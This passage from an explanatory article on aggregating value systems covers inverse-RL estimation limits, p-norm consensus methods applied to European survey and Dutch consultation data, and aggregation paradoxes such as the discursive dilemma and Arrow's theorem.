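| Pairs ranked correctly with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

In Roadworld, the program reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but got some of their weights wrong. Faster roads tend to use less fuel, so the roads that are better for efficiency are usually better for sustainability too. One driver's weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

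Such errors hardly matter for predicting routes, but they can matter a lot for choosing norms. Suppose a new speed limit promotes sustainability by 0.8, harms efficiency by 0.2 and doesn't affect comfort. The limit scores −0.13 with the driver's true weights but 0.03 with the learned weights, so the program would wrongly treat the driver's values as favouring it.

The simulated agents were also easier to learn from than people. They followed a weighted sum by design, and the program had access to their complete policies instead of a sample of journeys. It learned each value from 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld, far more than most people would answer. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to several value systems within one society.

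### Where estimates go wrong

Several value systems can explain the same choice. A driver who takes the motorway in the example above may give efficiency any weight from zero to about 2.7 times that of sustainability. Watching more of the driver's journeys narrows this range if the routes differ enough and the driver chooses sensibly.

Watching what people do can't reveal what they value without some assumption about how sensibly they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. The driver may want what the motorway offers and plan well, or want the opposite and plan as badly as possible. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple. Researchers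 therefore have to add assumptions that they can't get from behaviour. The Súdwest-Fryslân methods, for example, depend on people's stated reasons being the ones that moved them, but Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgements come mainly from intuition.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents whose patience changes with how soon a reward will come, as people's seems to. This is only a modest departure from the usual assumptions, but they found that an observer generally can't learn enough about such an agent's preferences from its behaviour to determine what the agent should do.

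The same person may also answer the same question differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants in two studies, of 30 and 82 people, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged some pairs repeatedly, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, their answers were consistent at least 99% of the time on easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on controversial ones. They changed their answers more often when they found a decision difficult. Estimates of people's priorities depend heavily on difficult cases, so it makes sense to repeat some of them on another day.

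The participants may not represent the population. *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes* notes that offline consultations attract too many people who feel directly affected, and that officials often doubt whether they speak for the public. Online consultations are supposed to reach a wider group, but asking for written reasons narrows it again. In Súdwest-Fryslân, 500 of the 1,376 participants (36%) wrote none, so methods that rely on written reasons can't be used for them.

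Finally, priorities can change with context, even during a single journey. A driver may put efficiency first on the open road and sustainability first in a crowded neighbourhood, and one set of weights would describe neither. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for each context, but a program may also have to work out from the driver's behaviour when the context changes.

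## Combining many value systems into one by minimising distance

A designer who has estimated everyone's value system still needs a single system for choosing norms. The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues (2022) picks the value system closest to everyone's. A parameter $p$ determines what "closest" means, and changing it can change which value ranks first. The distance comes from *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016), which argues that three well-known ethical principles are special cases of it.

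### The distance and the parameter p

Each person $i$ supplies two tables of numbers. The judgement table $J_i$ holds their judgement functions for every value and action, and the preference table $P_i$ holds their grades for every pair of values. Everyone has to use the same values and the same actions. Each person also has a weight $w_i$, called social influence. The distance between a proposed consensus $J_S$ and everyone's judgements is

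$$U_p = \left[\sum_i w_i \sum_h \left|J_i[h] - J_S[h]\right|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

where $h$ runs over the cells of the table. The consensus is the table that makes $U_p$ smallest. A second, separate calculation does the same for the preference tables.

Suppose five neighbours with equal weights grade security over freedom at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Three candidates for the consensus compare as follows:

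| Candidate | Sum of distances ($p=1$) | Sum of squared distances ($p=2$) | Largest distance ($p=\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, the median | 1.00 | 0.420 | 0.60 |
| 0.38, the mean | 1.08 | 0.388 | 0.52 |
| 0.50, the midpoint of the extremes | 1.40 | 0.460 | 0.40 |

The median has the smallest sum of distances. A small step up from 0.30 moves the consensus away from three neighbours and towards only two, so the total grows, and a small step down also increases it. The fifth neighbour could answer 0.5 or 1.0 instead of 0.9 without changing the result. Squaring makes long distances count for more, so at $p=2$ the fifth neighbour pulls the consensus up to the mean. At $p=\infty$ only the largest distance matters, so the consensus is 0.5, halfway between the neighbours at 0.1 and 0.9. The other three could give any grades in between without changing it.

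Because of the root in the formula, a person's weight multiplies their distance by $w_i^{1/p}$, so weights matter less as $p$ grows. A weight of 100 multiplies the distance by 100 at $p=1$, by 10 at $p=2$, by about 1.6 at $p=10$ and by 1.05 at $p=100$. In the limit as $p$ goes to infinity, everyone with a positive weight counts equally.

Whether weights still matter at $p=\infty$ depends on where they appear in the formula. Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, put them inside the power, as $w_i^p$, so they still have an effect at infinity. If the neighbour at 0.1 has twice the weight of the others, the consensus moves from 0.50 to about 0.37. But this also means that the weights are squared at $p=2$, so a person with a weight of 2 counts four times as much as a person with a weight of 1.

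### Solving it as a regression

Regression fits unknown numbers to data by making the errors as small as possible, and the consensus is a simple case of it. Lera-Leri and colleagues write the problem as

$$\text{minimise } \lVert Ax - b\rVert_p$$

Here $x$ is the consensus table written as one column, and $b$ stacks everybody's answers in the same order. The matrix $A$ stacks one identity matrix per person, so each person's answers are compared with the same $x$. Each person's block in $A$ and $b$ is also multiplied by $w_i^{1/p}$. With eight judgements from each of 34 countries, $b$ has 272 entries and $A$ has 272 rows and 8 columns.

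For $p=1$ and $p=\infty$, linear programming solves the problem. For $p=2$, the answer is the weighted mean of each cell. For other values, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares, which solves a $p=2$ problem, changes the weight of each error according to its size, and repeats. They describe their version as guaranteed to converge for any $p$, but Adil, Peng and Sachdeva (2019) proved this only for $p \geq 2$, in *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression*. The basic form of the algorithm can diverge at a $p$ of about 3.5, according to *Fast Algorithms for ℓp-Regression* (2022).

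The gap between $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ shouldn't be much of a problem for a designer. At any finite $p$, no cell of the consensus affects another, so the designer can search for each cell's number separately, using simple methods.

### Value systems for 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on the value systems they had built for 34 countries from the European Values Study, treating each country as one member of a society. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* reuses these value systems and gives more detail on the three survey questions behind them:

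1. Respondents rated the importance of religion in their lives from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all). Those who answered 1 or 2 counted as religious, and the rest as permissive. The religious share became the country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness.
2. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 whether divorce can be justified. The religious group's answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, became religiosity's judgement of divorce, and the other group's answers became permissiveness's judgement.
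3. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that gay couples are as good parents as other couples. Rescaled in the same way, this became the judgement of adoption.

The survey didn't ask about *not* doing these things, so Lera-Leri and colleagues scored not doing an action as the negative of the score for doing it. This scoring rules out supererogatory acts, which were the reason for having two judgement functions.

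The conversion also treats the share of people who hold a value as the strength of the preference for it. A country where 60% of people find religion fairly important gets the same 0.60 as one where 60% find it extremely important. And people who say religion is unimportant to them are not necessarily permissive. In Azerbaijan they judged gay parents at −0.85, slightly more harshly than religious Azerbaijanis did at −0.83, yet the calculation uses −0.85 as the permissive judgement.

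In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues published these results for four values of $p$:

| Weights | $p$ | Preference for religiosity | Religiosity on adoption | Religiosity on divorce | Permissiveness on adoption | Permissiveness on divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | 0.013 | −0.054 | 0.318 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.535 | −0.224 | 0.031 | −0.032 | 0.315 |
| Equal | 3 | 0.548 | −0.200 | 0.029 | −0.029 | 0.280 |
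| Population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.123 | 0.187 | 0.503 |
| Population | 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.111 | 0.059 | 0.400 |
| Population | 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.364 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | 0.027 | −0.077 | 0.159 |

With equal weights, religiosity ranks above permissiveness at every $p$, and both values count against adoption by gay couples. With population weights and $p=1$, permissiveness ranks higher and neither value counts against adoption, because Germany, France and Britain are large and fairly secular. Religiosity overtakes permissiveness between $p=2$ and $p=3$, as the consensus moves towards the most extreme country, Georgia, where 94% of people find religion important. At $p=\infty$, both sets of weights necessarily give the same result.

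For $p=1$, the method takes a separate weighted median for each cell, and a weighted median is normally one member's number. The population-weighted row therefore combines numbers from different countries and matches no single country's value system. To two decimals, the preference of 0.444 is Austria's, the judgement of adoption under religiosity is Switzerland's, the judgement of divorce under religiosity is Italy's, and the judgement of adoption under permissiveness is Portugal's.

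### When several answers are equally good

With equal weights at $p=1$, religiosity comes out narrowly ahead only because the software happened to pick that result from a range of equally good ones. In the 2022 paper's table of countries, 17 prefer religiosity and 17 prefer permissiveness, and the two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Moving the consensus between those two numbers brings it closer to 17 countries and equally further from the other 17, so the total distance doesn't change. Any consensus from 0.48 to 0.51 is therefore equally good, including 0.504 (religiosity first) and 0.496 (permissiveness first).

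The usual conventions don't settle it either. Most textbooks take the midpoint of the two middle numbers as the median, which gives 0.495 and ranks permissiveness first. Another option is the number that the consensus approaches as $p$ falls towards 1, which is about 0.509 on the published country figures and ranks religiosity first. The two values are best treated as tied, which matters because a method that selects norms from a ranking depends on which value comes first. For rankings in their Dutch case, Lera-Leri and colleagues treat two values as tied if their positions differ by no more than 0.05. They apply no such tolerance to the European grades, and they report 0.504 against 0.496 as a preference for religiosity.

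At infinity, the consensus preference is unique, but it depends on only two countries. Czechia has the lowest preference for religiosity, at 0.22, and Georgia the highest, at 0.94, so the consensus is their midpoint, 0.58. If the other 32 countries all moved to 0.25, or all to 0.90, the consensus would not change.

The judgements at infinity are less determinate, because the formula looks only at the largest distance anywhere in the table. The countries disagree most over permissiveness's judgement of adoption, which runs from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. Whatever the consensus, one of those two will be at least 0.775 away from it. That cell has to sit at the midpoint, about −0.08. The other cells can move freely as long as they leave no country more than 0.775 away:

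| Judgement | Lowest country | Highest country | Equally good answers at $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissiveness on adoption | −0.85 | 0.70 | −0.075 only |
| Religiosity on adoption | −0.83 | 0.54 | −0.235 to −0.055 |
| Religiosity on divorce | −0.50 | 0.56 | −0.215 to 0.275 |
| Permissiveness on divorce | −0.45 | 0.76 | −0.015 to 0.325 |

So at infinity the method doesn't determine whether religiosity counts in favour of divorce. It also doesn't determine a single figure for the judgement of divorce under permissiveness. Lera-Leri and colleagues reported 0.234 in 2022 and 0.159 in 2024 from the same survey, and both are optimal.

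Taking the midpoint of the extremes in each cell separately removes this ambiguity. The consensus approaches those midpoints as $p$ grows, and the 2024 figures are all within 0.005 of them. This doesn't help with the cell whose value is already unique, though. That value depends on Azerbaijan's −0.85, the figure there is least reason to treat as a measure of permissiveness.

### Where one zone ends and the other begins

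Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p=1$ utilitarian and $p=\infty$ egalitarian. To classify the values of $p$ in between, they compute the consensus for many of them and measure how far each one is from the utilitarian and egalitarian consensuses. The transition point is the $p$ whose consensus is equally far from both. Smaller values of $p$ form the utilitarian zone and larger ones the egalitarian zone. They also define a limit point, above which increasing $p$ hardly changes the consensus.

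For a single number, the value at the transition point is halfway between the two ends of its range. With population weights, the preference for religiosity ranges from 0.444 to 0.580, and the 2022 paper gives 0.512 at the transition point. In the European data, the transition comes between $p=2$ and $p=3$, and the limit point is 6 for preferences and 7 for judgements. In the Dutch data, the transition is near 3 and the limit points are 13 and 15.

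The same value of $p$ can therefore fall in different zones for the two tables. With population weights, $p=2.5$ is egalitarian for European judgements but slightly utilitarian for preferences. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision makers to plot both sets of distances and choose a value of $p$ that leans egalitarian in both or utilitarian in both. Since the two calculations are separate, a decision maker can also use a different $p$ for each.

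The transition point is ambiguous because the solution at $p=1$ is not unique. With equal weights and a $p=1$ solution of 0.504, the halfway mark is 0.542. The $p=2$ solution is the mean, 0.535, which is below that mark, so $p=2$ is in the utilitarian zone. If the software had returned 0.48, an equally good solution at $p=1$, the halfway mark would be 0.53 and $p=2$ would be in the egalitarian zone.

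The plots also don't show which zone to prefer, or what a choice within a zone commits a society to. At $p=1$ a society adopts the median member's position, and at $p=\infty$ it adopts the midpoint between the two extremes. It's hard to describe $p=3$ in similarly simple terms. Salas-Molina and colleagues concede that values other than 1, 2 and infinity "may have a complex semantic interpretation".

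Their own method lets stakeholders use different values of $p$ and minimises a combination of the resulting distances. A plain combination was heavily biased towards $p=1$, because the sum of everybody's disagreements is much larger than the largest single disagreement. They correct this by putting the distances on a common scale before adding them.

### Energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân

The 2024 paper extends the formula to lists and tables of any dimension, so people can supply a ranking instead of grades for every pair of values. Lera-Leri and colleagues used this on the value systems of 795 participants in the Dutch energy consultation. Each resident's ranking gives the five values positions from 1 to 5, with ties allowed, and all residents have equal weight. The consensus positions were:

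| $p$ | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At infinity all five values tie, as they usually will in large groups. A value gets position 3 if at least one resident ranks it first and at least one ranks it last. With 795 residents, this is almost certain to happen for every value, so the supposedly fairest consensus contains no information about what the residents want.

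The results were worse for the other half of the value system, the table of ones and zeros that links values to policy options. At $p=1$, the consensus table is all zeros, meaning that no value is relevant to any option, because the median of yes-or-no data is just the majority answer for each cell. At $p=\infty$, every cell is 0.5, because that is the midpoint whenever at least one person disagrees with the rest.

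The mean is the only one of the three that a council could use, since it gives the share of residents who made each link. 45.2% of residents linked leadership to "the municipality takes the lead", 39.6% linked self-determination to "residents do it themselves", and 34.9% linked nature to large-scale generation. The median discards these links because fewer than half of residents made each one.

Part of the problem is that the tables were sparse. The shares add up to fewer than three links per resident, whereas Liscio and colleagues' estimates from the same consultation kept about 16. The 2024 tables seem to record mostly what residents wrote down, so a resident who explained two choices in a sentence each would have zeros in nearly every cell. With the fuller tables, the $p=1$ consensus would probably not have been empty.

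Lera-Leri and colleagues also examine how including the minority changes the gap between each resident and the consensus. For the rankings, moving from $p=1$ to infinity reduces the largest gap from 3 positions to 2 and raises the average gap by 8%, but the result is a five-way tie. For the links between values and options, the largest gap falls from 1 to 0.5 while the average rises from about 0.09 to 0.5, so every resident is equally far from the consensus in every cell. Gaps alone are a poor guide to choosing $p$, because they don't measure whether the consensus still distinguishes one value or option from another.

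### Are "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" the right names?

Salas-Molina and colleagues explain the labels with a choice between a parking lot and a bike lane in a city where most people drive. The parking lot yields the most total welfare, so it is the utilitarian choice. The bike lane helps the cyclists, who are the worst-off group, so it is the choice that fits the philosophy of John Rawls. The example compares what people get, whereas a distance to a consensus measures how far the official value system is from a person's own. That gap may harm a person greatly, or not at all if the norms chosen from the official system never affect them. In the formula, the worst-off person is the one whose values are furthest from the consensus, and that person could be rich.

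Calling only $p=1$ utilitarian is also arbitrary. Utilitarians add up everyone's utility, and if each person loses utility equal to their distance from the consensus raised to the power $p$, then minimising distance with any finite $p$ maximises the total. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* maximises the sum of such utilities within each group, using squared distances scaled so that people lose more when the group departs from them on a value they care about. It then suggests that the outcome could be considered egalitarian. The choice of $p$ sets how fast a person's loss grows with distance. At $p=1$, two people who are each 0.3 from the consensus are as bad as one person who is 0.6 away, and at $p=2$ the one person is twice as bad as the two together. How fast people's losses actually grow is a factual question, and none of these papers tests it.

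At infinity, the method protects the worst case, but it measures this by a person's disagreement on a single judgement rather than across all their judgements. If one person differs from the consensus by 0.5 on all eight judgements, and another differs by 0.6 on one and agrees on the other seven, the formula treats the second as worse off. When Salas-Molina and colleagues set out the calculation for infinity, they instead limit each member's *total* disagreement, which is closer to Rawls and can give a different consensus.

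González-Pachón and Romero treat equality as a separate principle from protecting the worst case. This principle, named after Marx, requires everyone's weighted distance to be the same. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave it out because the equations often have no solution.

With the plainer names "median", "mean" and "midpoint of the extremes", a council could see at once what it was choosing. The ethical labels also wrongly suggest that the options run from one moral theory to its opposite and include everything in between. No value of $p$ produces the rule of multiplying people's utilities, which penalises any option that leaves someone with almost nothing. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compared this rule with adding utilities, and participants strongly preferred the compromises that came from multiplying.

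## Checking whether the consensus represents the people behind it

The distances in the last section measure how far apart tables of numbers are, but residents will judge an official value system by the norms it leads to. A system can be as close as possible to everyone's tables and still reject something everyone supports.

Two people who both rank security first may want opposite policies. Votes on concrete options don have this problem, because two people who vote for the same park are choosing the same thing. A ranking of values is also only an input to later decisions. Anyone checking a consensus therefore has to look at the priorities, how people interpret them, and the decisions that come from combining them.

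### Four choices behind a method

Abia Alonso and colleagues sort possible methods by four design choices, one of which is whether people may keep personal interpretations of the values or must share a single one. Personal interpretations can cancel out, as they did for the two mourners. Suppose everyone gives security a weight of 0.7 and thrift a weight of 0.3, but half think security requires armed citizens and half think it requires gun control. On security, the first half scores a proposal to issue gun permits at 1 and the second half scores it at −1, so the average is 0. On thrift, everyone scores it at −0.5 because permits cost money. The official verdict is therefore −0.15, decided entirely by a minor concern about cost, while the real verdicts of the two halves are 0.55 and −0.85.

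A shared definition would avoid this, but someone has to choose it, and either choice would go against half the population's view. In the longer version of the paper, Abia and colleagues suggest leaving out any value whose interpretations vary by more than a set threshold. Here, that would remove the one value everybody put first from the official system. They also suggest splitting the label in two, which would keep the value in.

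Abia Alonso and colleagues also suggest how to choose the parameter $p$: $p=1$ when participants are representative, $p=\infty$ when a minority needs special care, such as people who need ramps instead of stairs, and something in between when poorer residents are under-represented. But raising $p$ gives more influence to people with unusual values, who may not be the under-represented residents. If poorer residents hold moderate views, a higher $p$ gives them even less influence. Giving each of them a larger personal weight $w_i$ corrects for turnout more directly, at least when $p$ is low enough for weights to matter.

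A council must also choose between a general method and one built for a particular purpose. Lera-Leri and colleagues' method is general, and Abia Alonso and colleagues think it is good enough for a small town that can't afford anything better. Finally, the council must decide whether to calculate a value system or have residents deliberate until they agree on one.

### How averaging can overturn a unanimous verdict

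Lera-Leri and colleagues combine judgements in one calculation and priorities in another, which can go wrong. Suppose person 1 cares only about value A, person 2 cares only about value B, and each person's verdict on an action is the sum of their judgements, each multiplied by the weight they give that value.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Judgement by A | Judgement by B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
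| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both people strongly approve of the action, but the consensus is mildly against it. Person 1 judges the action terrible by value B (−1) but doesn't care about B. That −1 still goes into the average judgement, and it affects the consensus because averaging the weights gives B some weight.

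For averages, there is an exact formula for the size of the error:

$$\text{consensus verdict} = \text{average verdict} - \sum_v \operatorname{cov}(w_v, \alpha^+_v)$$

The covariance for a value is positive if the people who give it more weight also judge the action more favourably by it. Here it is 0.45 for each of the two values. Subtracting both from the average verdict of 0.8 gives the verdict from average weights, 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. Positive covariance is probably common, since people who care about a value may well interpret it to fit what they already support. If everyone interprets the values the same way, the covariance is zero and average weights give exactly the average verdict.

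Medians can do worse. Suppose three people each care about only one value, a different one for each person. Each person judges the action at 0.8 on their own value and at −1 on the other two's values, so everyone's verdict is 0.8. But two of the three judgements on each value are −1, so all three medians are −1, and the consensus verdict is −1, the strongest possible condemnation.

No other value of $p$ solves the problem, and neither does any other formula that treats people equally and combines the two tables separately. If the two people in the earlier example swap judgements but keep their weights, both condemn the action at −1. The sets of weights and judgements are unchanged, so the formula must return the same consensus as before. It therefore gives the same verdict when everyone approves as when everyone condemns, and at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

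### The discursive dilemma and related theorems

Legal scholars found a similar problem in courts. Suppose a court awards damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused the harm. In the discursive dilemma, which Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986 as the "doctrinal paradox", a majority of judges accepts each condition but a majority also rejects the award. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives a version in which the judges are unanimous:

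| Judge | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by applying the law |

In this case, the court can avoid the problem by requiring more than two-thirds of the judges to accept each condition. But Nehring proves that if a decision requires, say, at least two of four criteria, every rule for voting on the criteria separately can overturn a unanimous verdict, unless it lets one person dictate the result.

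Some of Nehring's assumptions fit value systems well. The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues computes each cell separately, and one agreed formula turns the cells into a verdict. But Nehring's theorem applies to yes-or-no answers, while judgements and weights are numbers.

A closer match is a theorem from *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979), about people who choose by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how much they want it. If a group combines its members' probabilities separately from their preferences, and respects unanimity about both probabilities and final choices, then the group's probabilities must be those of a single person. Value weights that add up to 1 work like probabilities in this arithmetic, and judgements work like preferences, so a cleverer way of averaging is unlikely to get around the theorem.

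Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns the priorities alone. It applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group;
- the group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two;
- no single person always gets their way.

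Whether this affects a consensus depends on what people supply and what the method returns. Lera-Leri and colleagues' 2022 method returns a grade for every pair of values, and these grades may not form a ranking. Suppose three people rank freedom, safety and equality in the orders FSE, SEF and EFS, with a grade of 1 for each preference. At $p=1$, the consensus puts freedom above safety, safety above equality and equality above freedom. At $p=2$ the cycle remains, with grades of 0.67, and at $p=\infty$ all three values tie, so none of these results gives a norm-selection method an order to use.

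Their 2024 method, when it uses average positions, always returns a ranking but breaks the second condition. If three people rank freedom first, safety second and equality third, and two rank safety first, equality second and freedom third, then safety comes first overall, with an average position of 1.6 against 1.8 for freedom. If the two then move equality to last place, freedom comes first, with 1.4 against 1.6 for safety, even though nobody has changed how they rank freedom against safety.

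Numerical weights avoid the theorem because they contain more information than a ranking. Using them requires assuming that a weight of 0.4 means the same thing whoever gives it.

### When a unanimous verdict should count

Overruling everybody can sometimes be justified. Nehring argues that unanimity is compelling when a group is deciding in its own interest, but much weaker when its members share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. A court owes the parties a ruling that follows from its findings, whereas residents choosing rules for their own street don't owe anyone an explanation, so it's hard to see what could justify imposing a rule they all oppose.

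Unanimity can also rest on contradictory beliefs. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), two camps both support a two-thirds rule for passing an amendment because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side, which can't be true of both. The two people in the example above could also agree because of contradictory beliefs. If person 1 thinks a curfew prevents crime but ruins shops, and person 2 thinks the opposite, they disagree about facts, and the council should find out what curfews do before relying on their agreement. If they agree on the facts and differ only in what they mean by the values, the council has no factual dispute to resolve and no reason to treat the consensus of −0.1 as wiser than their own judgments.

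Economists who face this conflict either weaken the unanimity requirement or accept less rational group preferences, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026). Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, defend weakening the requirement when the people or theories being combined are not equally reliable on every action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital must choose between saving scarce insulin and saving an unconscious patient. The robot can't predict well how many lives the insulin will save, so Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism less weight for that option.

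When the theories' weights vary by action, an option can lose even though every theory scores it highest. Suppose utilitarianism scores two actions at 10 and 8, and a rule-based theory scores them at 2 and 1. If utilitarianism has a weight of 0.1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, and the rule-based theory has the remaining weight, the totals are 2.8 and 4.5, so the second action wins. Szabo and Modgil don't regard such reversals as necessarily bad. But this one happens only because utilitarianism uses larger numbers, so giving it less weight lowers an action's total. That looks more like a problem of scale than a reason to reject the action that both theories rank first.

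### Choosing a value system by its decisions

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose choosing the value system whose decisions are as similar as possible to those that each person's own system would lead to, a principle they call minimal decision divergence. For a participatory budget, this would mean working out which proposals each resident's values would fund, then looking for the value system whose list of funded proposals is closest to all of those lists.

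A master's thesis by Abia Alonso (2025) works out a version for people who share interpretations and differ only in their weights. If $J_k(a)$ is person $k$'s verdict on action $a$, and $J_S(a)$ is the verdict of the consensus, the method chooses the consensus weights that minimise

$$\left[\sum_k \sum_a \left|J_k(a) - J_S(a)\right|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

The full formula also includes verdicts on *not* doing each action. In the thesis's example, three people judge commuting by car. One cares only about freedom, which judges it at 1. The others care only about the environment and only about efficient transport, and both of those values judge it at −1. Combining the weights directly gives each value a third, whatever the $p$. Combining by verdicts gives:

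| $p$ | Consensus verdict | Freedom | Environment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Abia Alonso proves that the average weights are a solution for both methods at $p=2$, and that the methods also agree if there are only two people or only two values. In random tests at $p=1$ with ten values and at least three people, the two methods never ranked the values in the same order.

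The thesis also claims that the solution is unique for any $p$ above 1, but its example contradicts this. When $p$ is infinite, only the 0.50 for freedom is fixed. The other half could go entirely to the environment, and the verdict would still be 0.

The same thing happens with real data. Abia Alonso applied the method to 36 European countries, with four values and two actions, divorce and adoption by gay couples. At infinity, the published weights are 0.26 for religiousness, 0.09 for permissiveness, 0.34 for liberalism and 0.31 for conservatism. Weights of 0.35, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.21 lead to practically the same verdicts, about 0.22 on divorce and −0.07 on adoption. Liberalism ranks first in the published set, but religiousness ranks first in the other. Two actions can't determine four weights, so a council that used either ranking to decide about something else, such as euthanasia, would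 be relying on whichever weights the software happened to return.

This makes the method best suited to a known list of decisions. When people have personal interpretations, it can also fail to determine the reasons for a decision. In the two-person example, it correctly returns a verdict of 0.8, but that verdict could come from person 1's value system, person 2's, or one in which the action scores 0.8 on both values, which neither person believes.

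The other drawback is the computation required. Comparing verdicts on a few actions is fast. Abia Alonso solved the random example for 301 values of $p$ with both methods in under two minutes. Comparing whole budgets is harder, because 20 proposals can form more than a million sets. Abia and colleagues suggest sampling the possible decisions when there are too many to compare, which gives only an approximate answer.

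*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* applies the principle indirectly, by keeping each group's value system within limits that every member accepts. This prevents large departures from anyone's values. But the limits don't guarantee similar decisions, because a small change in weights can reverse the decision on a norm whose score is close to zero.

### Exaggerating to move the result

People who know how the consensus works may misstate their ratings to shift the result. Suppose three people rate a value at 5, 9 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the first wants the result to be as close to 5 as possible.

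| First person's answer | Median | Mean | Midpoint of the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | 9 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0 (exaggerated) | 9 | 6.33 | 5 |

Exaggerating doesn't help the first person if the group uses the median, because any answer below 9 leaves it unchanged and an answer above 9 moves it the wrong way. Exaggerating moves the mean part of the way to the result they want, and the midpoint all the way. The difference between the mean and the midpoint grows in large groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of 795 residents can move the mean by at most about 0.001, but may be able to move the midpoint by 0.5. The midpoint is supposed to protect minorities, but it is also the easiest setting for one dishonest person to exploit.

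The median protects less than it seems to, because people care about decisions and each decision depends on many cells. In the example where three people all approved of an action but the medians gave a verdict of −1, suppose the first person claims to judge the action at 1 by the two values they don't care about. The medians for those values rise to 0.8, and with equal weights the consensus verdict becomes 0.2, so the action passes. The lie benefits the first person even at $p=1$, and in this case it gets all three people what they want.

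### Deliberation instead of calculation

Residents could instead meet and talk. In the two-person example, the two would learn from a short conversation that they both approve of the action, and they wouldn't need a consensus value system. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that discussion can uncover arguments people had missed and lead them to compromise voluntarily, whereas a formula imposes the result. They also cite studies finding that people who fail to agree on an answer may still agree on what the question means. That would help with interpretations, which are the hardest part to average. A citizens' panel may also cost a small town less than collecting and labelling enough data to estimate everyone's values.

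However, the outcome of a discussion depends on who takes part. Groups can suppress dissent or move toward more extreme positions, and a second panel might reach a different conclusion. Discussion also takes time, and the people who have time for it may be unrepresentative.

The advantages of calculation are smaller than they sound. Abia Alonso and colleagues credit it with consistent results, formal guarantees and no need to recruit anyone, but at $p=1$ the same answers can support several different consensuses. They themselves say that Lera-Leri and colleagues' method satisfies some standard properties of voting rules only in very special cases. Somebody also still has to recruit the people whose values the software estimates.

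The two approaches can be combined. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers before each new round. They answer anonymously, which reduces the pressure to conform. For value systems, it would make sense to discuss what the values mean first and calculate priorities afterwards.

### Checks to run on any consensus

- List the actions that everyone approves or everyone condemns, and confirm that the consensus agrees. If it doesn't, find out whether people disagree about facts.
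- For every other action, count how many people's verdicts the consensus reverses.
- Plot people's judgements by each value. If they form two clusters with the consensus in the empty space between them, split the value.
- Look for other solutions that fit equally well, and treat two values as tied if their order changes between solutions.
- Remove one value at a time and see whether the others change places.
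- Replace one person's answers with the most extreme ones allowed, and see how far the result moves.
- Test the consensus on some actions that played no part in computing it.

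## Keeping several agreements instead of one

Clusters in people's judgements are a reason to split a value's label only if people in different clusters mean different things by it. They may instead agree on what safety means but disagree about how much it matters. If half a town gives safety a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the mean is 0.5, a weight that nobody gave it. A designer can then keep a separate value system for each cluster.

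### Agreements within limits

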